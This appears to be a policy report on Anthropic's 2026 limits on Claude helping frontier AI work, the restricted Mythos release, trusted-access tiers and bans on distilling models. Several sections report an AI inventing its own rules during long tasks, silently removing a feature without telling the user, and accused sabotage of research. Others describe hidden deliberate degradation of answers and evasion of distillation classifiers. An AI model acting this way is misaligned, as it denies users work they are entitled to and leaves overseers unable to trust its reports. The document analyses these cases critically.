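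Neyshabur's examples probably overstate the limit's reach, because Anthropic aimed it at the infrastructure for training very large models. The limit would mostly have affected medical researchers by mistake, though such mistakes are more likely under the broader, visible version.

Howard's objection is the hardest to answer. Anthropic describes extensive internal use of Mythos 5 before its release, including a study of how to steer models. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a later METR estimate that AI had sped up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. If the danger is the overall pace of AI development, Anthropic's own use adds to it as much as anyone's, and perhaps more, since it has one of the strongest models. Anthropic can still rely on its other concern and argue that progress is safer in its hands than in a less careful lab's.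 That argument works only if its safeguards are better, and Anthropic is poorly placed to judge whether they are.

### A lab's right to refuse

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued that Anthropic has legitimate reasons not to want others using its models to build frontier models, even if its motives include both safety and competition. Lambert agreed that Anthropic was within its rights. Breunig, a software developer discussed below, also saw no need to choose between the two motives. Mixed motives don't settle the legal question, because a measure has the same economic effect whatever its author intended.

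American law supports this defence because it imposes only a weak duty to deal with competitors. The exception from the Aspen ski case would be hard to use, since Anthropic attached the limit to Fable 5 from its first day and so ended no existing arrangement.

Whether the limits would break EU competition law depends on whether Anthropic is dominant, and leading a benchmark ranking for a few months is far from proof of that. If it were dominant, the lenient rules on refusing to supply probably wouldn't apply, because Anthropic sells access to Claude for other companies to build on. The hidden version of the limits would have been particularly hard to defend, because it lacked the transparency the European Commission expects.

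Even where a lab has the right to refuse a customer, that right is a poor defence of the June design. A customer who is refused can take their money elsewhere, but under the hidden limit Anthropic would have taken the money and returned work it had deliberately made worse. Mowshowitz, too, called that part a serious mistake.

### What independent testers can measure

Under the original rule, a university group testing how well Fable 5 could set up a large training run might have received weakened answers and published a low score. Nobody could have told whether the model lacked the skill or Anthropic had suppressed it. Outsiders would have underestimated the ability that worried Anthropic, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

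A visible fallback largely solves this problem, because testers can count how often it occurs and report the score as that of the product people can buy. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 this way, with the fallback to Opus 4.8 switched on. It also notes that independent evaluations of Mythos 5, the less restricted version, were not yet available. METR and the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model before release, but through arrangements with Anthropic. Groups without such an arrangement could examine only what the classifiers let through.

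Lambert worried more broadly about researchers outside the few frontier labs whose study of how these models work helps keep the technology safe. Some of that research involves building models, so a lab that limits this work also limits the people best able to check its claims, even if it does not intend to.

### The limit in Claude Fable 5.2

By 9 November 2026, when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had moved most of the restriction into training. According to the launch post, quoted in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026), Anthropic trained the new model while holding back the skills that could most directly speed up AI development. These include improving the design of large language models and optimising kernels, the small programs that do the core calculations on AI chips. In these areas the new model performs at about the level of Claude Opus 5.5.

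That level is fairly high. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 rates the model's AI research abilities at or slightly above those of Mythos 5.1. The cap therefore stopped these skills from improving in the new generation but probably took away nothing customers already had.

| | 9 June | 11 June | 9 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Fable 5 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.2 |
| What Anthropic does | Weakens answers | Sends requests to Opus 4.8 or refuses them | Caps some skills in training, with a fallback to Opus 5 for a few topics |
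| What the user sees | Nothing | A notice or a stated reason | A notice for fallbacks only |
| Where Anthropic disclosed it | System card | System card and at each request | Launch post, system card and at each fallback |

Anthropic said the cap did not affect hardware development, ordinary programming by AI agents or traditional machine learning research, including research on how models work internally. It also said it does not alter these abilities while the model is serving users. The remaining fallbacks cover a few topics, such as writing kernels for certain unusual chips.

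A cap in training avoids several problems of the June versions. It doesn't rely on a classifier's estimate of a customer's intent, so a harmless request doesn't go unanswered because it resembles a forbidden one. It also has no hidden rule treating some customers worse than others. But the cap affects everyone who works in the capped areas, including researchers with no plans to build a frontier model.

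The cap is closer to the neutral rule in the worked example, which raised every firm's costs by the same amount. It applies to Mythos 5.2 as well as Fable 5.2, so vetted partners get no advantage in these areas. If Anthropic's own researchers use the same model, the limit applies to them too, which would answer much of Howard's objection. But a lab can keep a more capable model for its staff, and outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic does.

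The cap brings back part of the old problem for independent testers. They can accurately measure how good Fable 5.2 is at speeding up AI research, but they can't infer from that how good a model Anthropic could have built. Even testers with special access to Mythos 5.2 would run into the same cap.

### The November accusations

On 24 November 2026 Pietro Schirano, chief executive of the software company MagicPath, wrote on X that Claude models try to sabotage machine learning research "at every stage". *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Schirano had worked for Anthropic on contract. *Developers Accuse Claude of Quietly Sabotaging Their Research* (Faisal, 2026) says the post drew 2.5 million views and other developers soon added their own complaints.

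| Claim | Evidence offered | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Schirano: Claude sabotages AI research | Personal experience, and Claude's admissions of "a mistake" | Ordinary errors, or the disclosed cap |
| A developer called Jacob: the behaviour recurred in a training run | Claude's learning curve at 24,000 steps beside that of Google's Gemini Neon at 4,000 | One model was better at the task |
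| Jake Kozloski, founder of the dating company Keeper AI: Claude secretly changed how the product handled race and IQ | A timestamped account of what the model did | Claude followed a rule it had made for itself |
| Tim Sweeney, head of Epic Games: Claude interrupted work on set theory | Personal account | Sweeney later said the complaint was about Anthropic's measures against distillation |

Anthropic spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus denied the accusation, telling Schirano that "we don't degrade answers about AI research at serving time" and pointing to the cap on some skills in training. In a longer post on 27 November, Arbus wrote that Anthropic had not trained Claude to sabotage work. Some reports looked like what the company calls overcaution, in which, during long tasks, Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it has invented. Anthropic says it is working to reduce this in future models.

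Some of the confusion came from the June episode. Arbus said people were sharing screenshots of an outdated system card for Fable 5. Faisal reports on a post that cited invisible interventions against frontier research, and calls the excerpt unverified. The excerpt closely resembles the real June text, which Anthropic withdrew within two days.

The public evidence does not show deliberate sabotage. Breunig had yet to see anyone publish full records of a session or an experiment that others could repeat. Claude's admissions are weak evidence, because a model will usually apologise to an annoyed user even if it made a good choice. Breunig also found that Claude would silently change several settings between experiments after an offhand remark, and saw similar problems with OpenAI's GPT models, GLM models, and even models with their guardrails removed. This pattern is consistent with a general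 weakness in models that work for long periods without checking in, and can be explained without a plan by Anthropic.

The cap also explains some of the disappointment. Fable 5.2 does worse than GLM-5.3 on a benchmark of AI development that Breunig cites. A researcher who expected the newest Claude to be the best at everything could easily read a disclosed limit as foul play.

Anthropic's denial leaves some things unexplained, though. If Kozloski's account is accurate, Claude agreed to add a feature, then removed it without reporting that it had. Many people would be glad if a model declined to build racial filters into a dating app, but it should decline openly. "Overcaution" describes the rule the model made for itself but does little to explain its failure to report the removal. The case also had nothing to do with frontier AI, so it isn't evidence of a campaign against competitors.

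Outsiders could test the accusation about research more directly by giving Claude the same programming task many times, describing it as part of a frontier AI project in half the runs and as something unrelated in the other half. If both descriptions called for the same skills and Claude did consistently worse in the frontier AI runs, the cap would not explain the gap. Publishing the complete records would let others check the result. The test could show a difference in treatment, but not whether Anthropic intended it.

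The June decision made the November denial harder to believe. Anthropic had already shown it was willing to secretly weaken answers, at least for a particular purpose, and customers can't inspect its servers to confirm that it has stopped. Similar distrust of Google led the CMA to require more disclosure and an outside trustee.

### Who pays, and can they switch?

Whether the limit raises rivals' costs to Anthropic's advantage depends on who bears the burden. Anthropic bore little of it, since the original version affected about 0.03 percent of traffic. Most of the burden falls on model builders that lack a frontier model of their own, such as small companies and university groups. OpenAI and Google can use their own models, so the limit slows Anthropic's closest competitors least.

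Developers whom the limits do affect lose the difference between Claude's best help and the next best. In June that gap was modest by general measures. Fable 5 led the Artificial Analysis index by four points over Opus 4.8, which answered flagged requests in Claude's apps. If a team could work 1.9 times as fast with unrestricted Fable 5 (METR's later figure for Anthropic) and 1.7 times as fast with the next-best model (an invented figure), losing Fable 5 would reduce its output by about a tenth.

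The hidden limit could have harmed customers more than a visible one, because customers switch models only if they know they have a reason to. Suppose a task takes 10 hours with Fable 5 at full strength, 13 hours with the next-best model and 16 hours with a secretly weakened Fable 5. A customer who knows about the limit switches and loses 3 hours, while one who doesn't stays and loses 6. Customers the limit never affected would also spend time checking answers they could otherwise have trusted.

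By November customers had better alternatives. Schirano had built a tool that sent such work to OpenAI's Astra or Google's Neon. Anthropic's prices had also fallen. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens (the units of text that models process) and $50 per million output tokens, while Fable 5.2 cost $8 and $40. A firm that had raised its rivals' costs would be under less pressure to cut its prices, but the cut doesn't prove that Anthropic lacks market power, because AI prices were falling generally.

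Enforcing limits on use also creates a risk for customers who compete with Anthropic, because Anthropic has to check their requests, which may reveal their plans. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days when they use Fable 5 or a model at least as capable, to manage malicious activity and not to train new models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a planned option to run the monitoring on data stored in the customer's own systems. That would help, as would a binding promise like the one Google gave the CMA, to use rivals' sensitive information only for the purpose for which they supplied it.

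Easy switching between AI providers weakens both the competition complaint and the safety case for Anthropic's limit. If a careless developer can get equally good help from another company, the limit barely slows it down. If it can't, the limit does slow it down, but also holds back careful competitors who need the same help. Anthropic therefore can't consistently argue that the limit makes the world much safer and leaves its competitors almost unharmed, unless the limit restricts only the careless ones. In June, when Anthropic had the two top-ranked models, the limit could have somewhat improved safety and somewhat harmed competitors. By late November, when a competitor's model was ahead on at least one benchmark of AI development, it probably did little of either.

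## Restricted release of Claude Mythos to chosen organisations

Two months before it limited Claude's help with building frontier AI, Anthropic withheld an entire model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. It judged the model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that attackers could do severe damage with it. On 7 April 2026, under Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations so that they could repair their systems first, while most of their competitors had to wait for access.

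### Who got access, and for what

The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven partners: the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Members were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Members would share information and best practices as far as they could, and Anthropic would report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

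On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any new member's software could be catastrophic, and for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing members this way makes sense for security, because each repair protects as many people as possible, but it also favours large organisations. A small company whose product competes directly with a member's could miss out because it has fewer customers.

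In *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, Scorah and Petras (2026) objected that the first group included no labour union or AI accountability organisation. Such organisations could have questioned how Anthropic chose the members, though they would have had little software to repair.

### Why defenders need a head start

A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, but defenders need more time. They have to confirm a flaw, write a patch, test it and get users to install it, while an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw. If everyone got the model on the same day, attackers could do a lot of damage before the patches were in place.

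Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an early update published on 22 May, reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a new version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Anthropic's previous best model.

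Some people doubted Anthropic's motives. Built In's *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited release "fear-based marketing". OpenAI was restricting a cybersecurity model of its own, however. It had earlier withheld GPT-2 as too dangerous, and the large-scale harm it feared did not occur. But the danger from Mythos Preview was easier to check. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, examined 1,752 flaws that the model had rated serious in open-source software. About 91 percent were real, and 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated.

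Finding flaws proved much faster than fixing them. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched 75. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down. Although this backlog is a good reason not to let thousands more people scan open-source code at once, it is a poor reason to stop companies scanning their own code. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for scanning a company's code, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a public model weaker than Mythos.

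In April Anthropic investigated a report that a small group in a private online forum had gained access to the model despite its restricted release.

### The antitrust objection

Madhavi Singh, deputy director of the Thurman Arnold Project at Yale, criticised Glasswing on competition grounds in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. Her article relies on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements between firms that restrain trade and, unlike Section 2, does not require a monopoly.

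Singh argues that members can secure their products before excluded rivals can, and that a private group of very powerful firms is exchanging technical information that could lead them to compete less. The arrangement might also be a concerted refusal to deal, in which several firms agree not to do business with another. American courts treat some of these agreements as illegal per se, so a plaintiff does not have to prove they harmed competition.

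Browsers are a poor example of an unfair head start. Singh argues that Google could secure its browser while competitors could not, but Mozilla, one of Chrome's main competitors, had the model too and released its repaired version of Firefox on 21 April. Microsoft was also a member, and other browsers built on Chromium can adopt Google's repairs. Many repairs also help people outside the group, since any company that runs Linux or Windows gets the patches.

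The argument is stronger for companies that sell security. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were members, while many of their smaller competitors were not. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reports that Palo Alto Networks, which normally discloses fewer than five vulnerabilities a month, disclosed 26 on 13 May, covering 75 separate defects. A security company with early access can fix its own products sooner, which gives it a better product to sell, and can learn to work with such models before its competitors do. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, which suggests they expected more than a minor advantage.

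Singh's main worry was that excluded firms would still be vulnerable when Anthropic released the model to everyone. Anthropic avoided this by blocking most such uses in Claude Fable 5, the public version it released in June. Whether the delay hurt excluded firms therefore depends on when attackers got a comparable model elsewhere.

If a firm needed three months to repair its software after getting access to the model, members would have finished in early July. Other companies could first scan their code with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on 21 August, so they would have finished in late November. If attackers got an equally capable model in early October, the excluded firms would have been exposed for about seven weeks longer than members. Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other AI companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months, between early December 2026 and early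 June 2027. If attackers got one in that period, the excluded firms would have finished their repairs anywhere from under two weeks to about six months beforehand.

### Anthropic's own security product

Singh focused on the members, but Anthropic also competes with security companies. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Claude Security scans began running on Mythos 5 on 21 August, while partners' products using the same model were still "coming soon". Anthropic therefore controlled an input that other security companies wanted and used it first in its own product. If Anthropic were dominant, European authorities could examine this as self-preferencing.

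Anthropic gives a good reason for using the model this way. Users of Claude Security can't prompt Mythos directly; they receive only a list of flaws and suggested repairs. This makes it much harder to use the model for attacks, though an attacker could still try to scan popular open-source code and keep the list.

The same design might have been a less restrictive alternative to the closed group. Claude Security had been available since about the beginning of May, so Anthropic could perhaps have run Mythos Preview in it months earlier and let excluded companies scan their own code, once it had a way to stop people scanning other people's software. In May Anthropic wrote that no company yet had strong enough safeguards for a general release, but a scanning tool needs weaker safeguards than a model that answers anything.

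### Sharing information and refusing to deal

Competitors who exchange prices or production plans can avoid competing without agreeing to do so. The US Department of Justice has therefore made clear that exchanging information can break the law on its own. Glasswing members are supposed to share technical findings, which are much less useful for avoiding competition. Apple would learn little about Microsoft's prices from a list of memory errors in Windows, though it might learn something from flaws in an unreleased product. Singh identifies a risk but does not show that members exchanged anything commercially sensitive.

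In May, Anthropic also offered qualifying customers the tools it had built with its partners, and Cisco published the specification for its own testing system. Both steps reduce the chance that the best practices of the group's members become a private standard.

A difficulty for the refusal-to-deal claim is that Anthropic picked the members, and Singh offers no evidence that they agreed with each other to keep anyone out. In *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998), the Supreme Court limited the per se rule for boycotts to agreements between direct competitors. A supplier that chooses its customers is outside that rule, though Google's membership complicates this because its Gemini models compete with Claude.

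Even a boycott by competitors is not always illegal per se. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a buying cooperative expelled a member shop. The Supreme Court held that for the per se rule to apply, the shop had to show that the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something essential for competing. Mythos Preview came closest to being essential in April, when it was well ahead of other models, and a security company would have had the best chance of proving that it was.

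The original confidentiality terms fit Singh's theory better than the choice of members does. Members could not tell outsiders about the flaws they found, so a company left out of the group got neither the model nor the warnings. Anthropic said that partners had asked for confidentiality at the outset, according to Becker's Hospital Review. If several competing members had insisted on keeping the findings from other firms, that would have looked more like a joint decision to exclude them. The request also has an innocent explanation, since no company wants others to publish flaws it has not yet fixed.

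Singh recommended that the members ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department would challenge a planned collaboration. The department issued such letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic to companies working together on protective equipment. A letter could have limited how long the exclusivity lasted and what members exchanged, and the department could have asked whether security required so short a list. A letter would not have prevented a later lawsuit, but it would have given someone other than Anthropic a reason to examine the restriction.

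### How public bodies responded

In late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to around 120. Officials had security concerns and worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more companies without limiting the government's own use, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The National Security Agency was among the users, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*.

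Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic replied, "Compute is not a constraint". After several weeks of work with the government, Anthropic made an expansion in June that was about twice as large as the one the White House had opposed. The government therefore shared responsibility with Anthropic for keeping companies out in May, and its reasons included its interest as a customer.

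Early access to Claude Mythos went mainly to American organisations, although Britain's AI Security Institute was able to test the model. The first group did not include ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic offered ENISA access in late May after the EU lobbied for it, but the two sides negotiated for months over the terms. A US export-control order in June interrupted access to Mythos 5 worldwide, and at first Anthropic could restore it only to approved American organisations.

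Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after selected partners received it. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. ENISA and the European Commission are drawing up a plan for structured access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026.

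**Warnings to outsiders.** Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive about the confidentiality terms. He argued in the letter, reproduced in his office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), that a large hospital or utility with Mythos should be able to warn smaller ones that run similar software. On 18 May, the day the letter became public, Anthropic announced that members could share their findings. Members could now warn regulators, other firms in their industry, open-source maintainers and the public. American Banker reports that Anthropic had told partners about the change in the preceding days.

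This mattered a lot for small banks, because JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners. Three days earlier, British financial authorities had told firms to take "active steps" against the cybersecurity risks of frontier AI. The change in terms let members share their findings but did not require them to.

None of these interventions came from a competition authority. Singh's article, written within weeks of the launch, mentions no antitrust investigation of Glasswing, though an authority could have made enquiries in private or opened an investigation later. The officials who intervened were mainly concerned with security, and only Gottheimer's request directly reduced the disadvantage of being outside the group.

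### From a chosen list to applications

On 6 October Anthropic opened Mythos-class models to applicants through its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously covered only less capable models. This is a form of trusted access, in which a lab gives a capability only to users it has vetted.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use a Mythos model for security work |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations |
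| 2 June | About 150 more, once they met Anthropic's security requirements |
| Late June | Approved US organisations only, for Mythos 5 |
| 21 August | Also Claude Enterprise customers, through Claude Security scans |
| 6 October | Also approved applicants, for Mythos 5.1 |
| November | Approved applicants, for Mythos 5.2 |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming flaws, and is open to individuals and organisations. Red Team Access lets organisations carry out authorised attacks to test defences. Specialized Access is for high-risk tests of systems such as power grids and interbank payments, and Anthropic reviews applications for it with the US government.

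Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has delayed Red Team decisions. A small testing firm without one of the recognised credentials needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. This helps stop criminals from setting up fake security companies, but it also keeps out some honest new firms.

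Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access. New applicants have to show what work they can't do in the tier below, and operating critical infrastructure does not qualify them on its own. The original members therefore keep a privileged position, although most defensive work needs only the lowest tier.

OpenAI was quicker to open its programme to many people. Trusted Access for Cyber began in February 2026, and in April OpenAI expanded it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*). Those in the highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic could have let in more users in April, because Mythos Preview may have been considerably more dangerous than OpenAI's model.

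| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals for the lowest tier, organisations for any | Individuals and organisations, with a separate government tier |
| What they must show | Identity and intended work, plus credentials or authorisation for the higher tiers | Identity, company details and intended work, with more checks for higher tiers |
| Who decides | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | OpenAI |
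| Use in products for customers | Each product needs separate approval | Needs OpenAI's written consent |
| After a refusal | May reapply after seven days | No appeal in the enterprise terms |
| Withdrawal of access | At Anthropic's sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies | At OpenAI's sole discretion, without a refund |

Neither company's published rules include an appeal to anyone outside the company. Reapplying to Anthropic helps an applicant who sent the wrong documents, but does little for one who thinks the criteria are unfair or that Anthropic wants to protect its own product. Anthropic's October criteria are much closer than its April list to the transparent, objective criteria the European Commission expects of a dominant firm. An outside appeal would check the remaining discretion without revealing any dangerous capability to the public.

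OpenAI's enterprise terms also limit a customer to using the models for its own staff's work. Gottheimer had asked OpenAI to let customers warn others about flaws. The terms don't prohibit this, although a customer's main contract may add confidentiality rules.

Mythos 5.2, the current version, is available to vetted security teams and life scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. It costs the same as Fable 5.2, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's default 30-day retention of customer data applies here too, so a security company that wants to compete with Claude Security may have to let Anthropic see how it works.

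### How soon others caught up

Organisations without access to Mythos soon had other suppliers. In May, according to Tech Brew, OpenAI and the French AI company Mistral were offering large organisations such as European banks their own counterparts to Mythos. By 9 June OpenAI had also given vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions. If these models were nearly as good as Mythos, the excluded firms were delayed by only a few weeks.

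Anthropic lists scores on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, of 61.7 percent for Mythos 5.1, 76.3 percent for Mythos 5.2 and 61 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. It is hard to tell from these how close the two companies' models were, because each lab's scores come from different tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to everyone with safeguards, scored 67.6 percent without those safeguards, more than Mythos 5.1. This is a better sign that the restricted models were losing their lead.

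Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, would limit exclusion more than a rival lab's service would, because a company can run one without a lab's approval and without sending its source code to anyone. The company needs enough computing power and staff who can set the model up, so this option suits a mid-sized security firm better than a small hospital. The model also has to be capable enough, and open-weight models have generally trailed the best closed ones by some months.

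Attackers can download open-weight models and remove their safeguards, so once one of these models matches Mythos Preview, there is no longer a security reason to withhold Mythos Preview. But labs keep releasing better models, and each new one can give the chosen organisations another head start. An excluded company that relies on open-weight models would then be about level with attackers, while the chosen organisations would be ahead of both.

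## Bans on copying models and refusals to supply rivals

American labs say that some of the open-weight models that help excluded companies catch up are partly copies of their own. The labs forbid customers to copy their models, citing safety and national security among other reasons. They have also stopped supplying competitors for plainly commercial reasons, and a customer who loses access may be unable to tell which kind of reason applied.

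### What copying saves

To distil a model, a company sends it many prompts, records the responses and trains its own model to give similar answers, all without needing the original's parameters. Labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and outsiders can distil those models too. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) describes how Stanford researchers built Alpaca, a small model that answered much as ChatGPT did, by training Meta's open-weight Llama on a set of ChatGPT's answers.

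Anthropic (2026), in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which gave it worked examples for training, and had Claude grade answers against set criteria to help steer a model's training.

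Anthropic did not estimate what this cost the companies, but they probably paid little for the answers. If an average exchange had 1,000 tokens of prompt and 3,000 of answer, 16 million exchanges would cost about $1.3 million at Anthropic's Opus prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Distillation also requires a base model and the chips to train it, but a company that has both can use it to skip a good deal of expensive research.

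When rivals copy a model, the lab that did the research keeps its lead for less time. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that represents six large AI companies on safety and security. In June he told a House subcommittee that foreign models now matched American ones after four to six months, down from 12 to 18, according to the transcript in Hendrix's *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (2026).

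For example, if a lab spends $1 billion on a model and earns an extra $150 million a month until a competitor matches it, a 15-month lead brings in an extra $2.25 billion. If the lead lasts only five months, it brings in $750 million, so the lab loses money and has less reason to build the next model.

Meserole linked the shrinking lead to distillation but offered only the evidence that the two happened together. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the UK AI Security Institute found a smaller change in cyber capabilities, where open-weight models trailed closed ones by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. Neither comparison separates the effect of distillation from that of the Chinese labs' own research.

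### What the contracts forbid

Brookings quotes the terms of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and Henderson and Lemley collected others.

| Company | What customers may not do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Build a competing product or service, or train a competing model, without its approval |
| Google | Use its AI services to develop models that compete with them |
| OpenAI | Use its models' output to develop models that compete with OpenAI |
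| Microsoft (Copilot) | Use the service or its data to create or improve any other AI service |
| Meta (Llama 2) | Use Llama or its output to improve any other large language model |

Anthropic's clause covers applications as well as models. A company that sells a coding tool built on Claude competes with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, so Anthropic could treat many of its customers as in breach. Meta, by contrast, dropped its ban with Llama 3.1 in 2024 and asked only that derived models carry the Llama name, though a company that gives its model away has less to lose from copies.

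Contract terms do little to stop customers who lie about who they are. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the Chinese labs went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary traffic. In February Anthropic said it had built classifiers to detect distillation patterns and tools to detect coordinated accounts. It also tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security researchers and startups, because fraudsters had used those categories most often. Claude Fable 5's fallback for suspected distillation followed in June.

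These checks also burden honest customers. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, described a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping AI products easy to use. Students and small companies are probably affected most, since they use the kinds of account that Anthropic now checks more closely.

Anthropic is also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for legitimate customers. Customers would find it hard to verify that their answers hadn't gotten worse, and Anthropic's hidden limit on frontier AI development gives them a good reason to want to check.

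These measures may do little to stop a determined copier. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model. If he is right, the classifiers failed to protect Fable even in its first weeks on sale. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that the administration accused Moonshot in late July while defending open-weight models in general.

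### Which reasons apply to a careful copier

Labs have a commercial reason to ban distillation, which is to protect their research spending. They also have a safety reason, which is that a copy acquires the original's abilities without its protections. Meserole (2026) made this argument in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, and it is sound but limited. Many of a lab's protections, such as classifiers and account monitoring, are outside the model, so training on the model's answers does not reproduce them. If the copier publishes the weights, users can also cheaply train away any refusals the copy has learned.

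Anthropic adds that foreign labs could pass the abilities they copy to armies, spies and censors. It also argues that distillation undermines American limits on advanced chip exports, which are meant to preserve the country's lead.

To separate these reasons, suppose the copier had safeguards as good as the original lab's.

| Copier with equal safeguards | Protecting investment | Preventing unsafe copies | National security |
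|---|---|---|---|
| American or European company that keeps its model closed | Applies | Does not apply | Mostly does not apply |
| American or European company that publishes the weights | Applies | Applies, because users can remove the safeguards | Applies in part, because anyone can download the model |
| Chinese company that keeps its model closed | Applies | Does not apply to ordinary users | Applies, because the state might get a version without safeguards |

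Only the commercial reason applies in every row. The contracts treat all three copiers alike, so as written they protect the labs' investment first, and safety only where the two coincide. Outside vetting could exempt careful companies, as with the limit on frontier development, but they would also have to keep the copied model closed. Anthropic's terms allow exceptions, but Anthropic decides who gets them.

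Safeguards would not satisfy every version of the national security argument either, because even a perfectly safe Chinese model would reduce the US advantage. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wants to restrict distillation "to keep our advantage over our adversary", according to the committee's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* (2026).

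Like patents, the labs' bans on copying models serve the legitimate aim of protecting investment. But patents expire and require inventors to publish their inventions, while the bans have no end date. The labs also trained their models on other people's writing and defend this in court as fair use. Henderson and Lemley object to letting the labs use the world's data freely while controlling what others learn from their own data.

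### What the labs share about copiers

*OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (Bloomberg Law, 6 April 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation that broke their terms. They founded the Forum with Microsoft in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. The Forum's *Progress Update* describes an existing system in which members exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, with legal controls to comply with antitrust law.

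US officials estimate that copying costs the labs billions of dollars in profit a year, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026). This estimate measures commercial harm, so it supports the labs' argument about investment but not their argument about safety. It would be too high if it assumed that everyone who uses a cheap copy would otherwise have bought the original.

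The cooperation seems to have been narrow. In June Meserole told the subcommittee that antitrust law had made the Forum cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that members had not discussed how to counter it. In written testimony, Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what firms may share, particularly on distillation. SpaceXAI and smaller companies are not members, so they don't get the Forum's warnings.

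Sharing evidence of fraud is fairly easy to defend. Just Security cites a think tank's list of useful items to share, including network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. Hashed prompts are scrambled codes that let two labs check whether they received the same prompt without revealing it. Each lab can then decide for itself whether to close an account.

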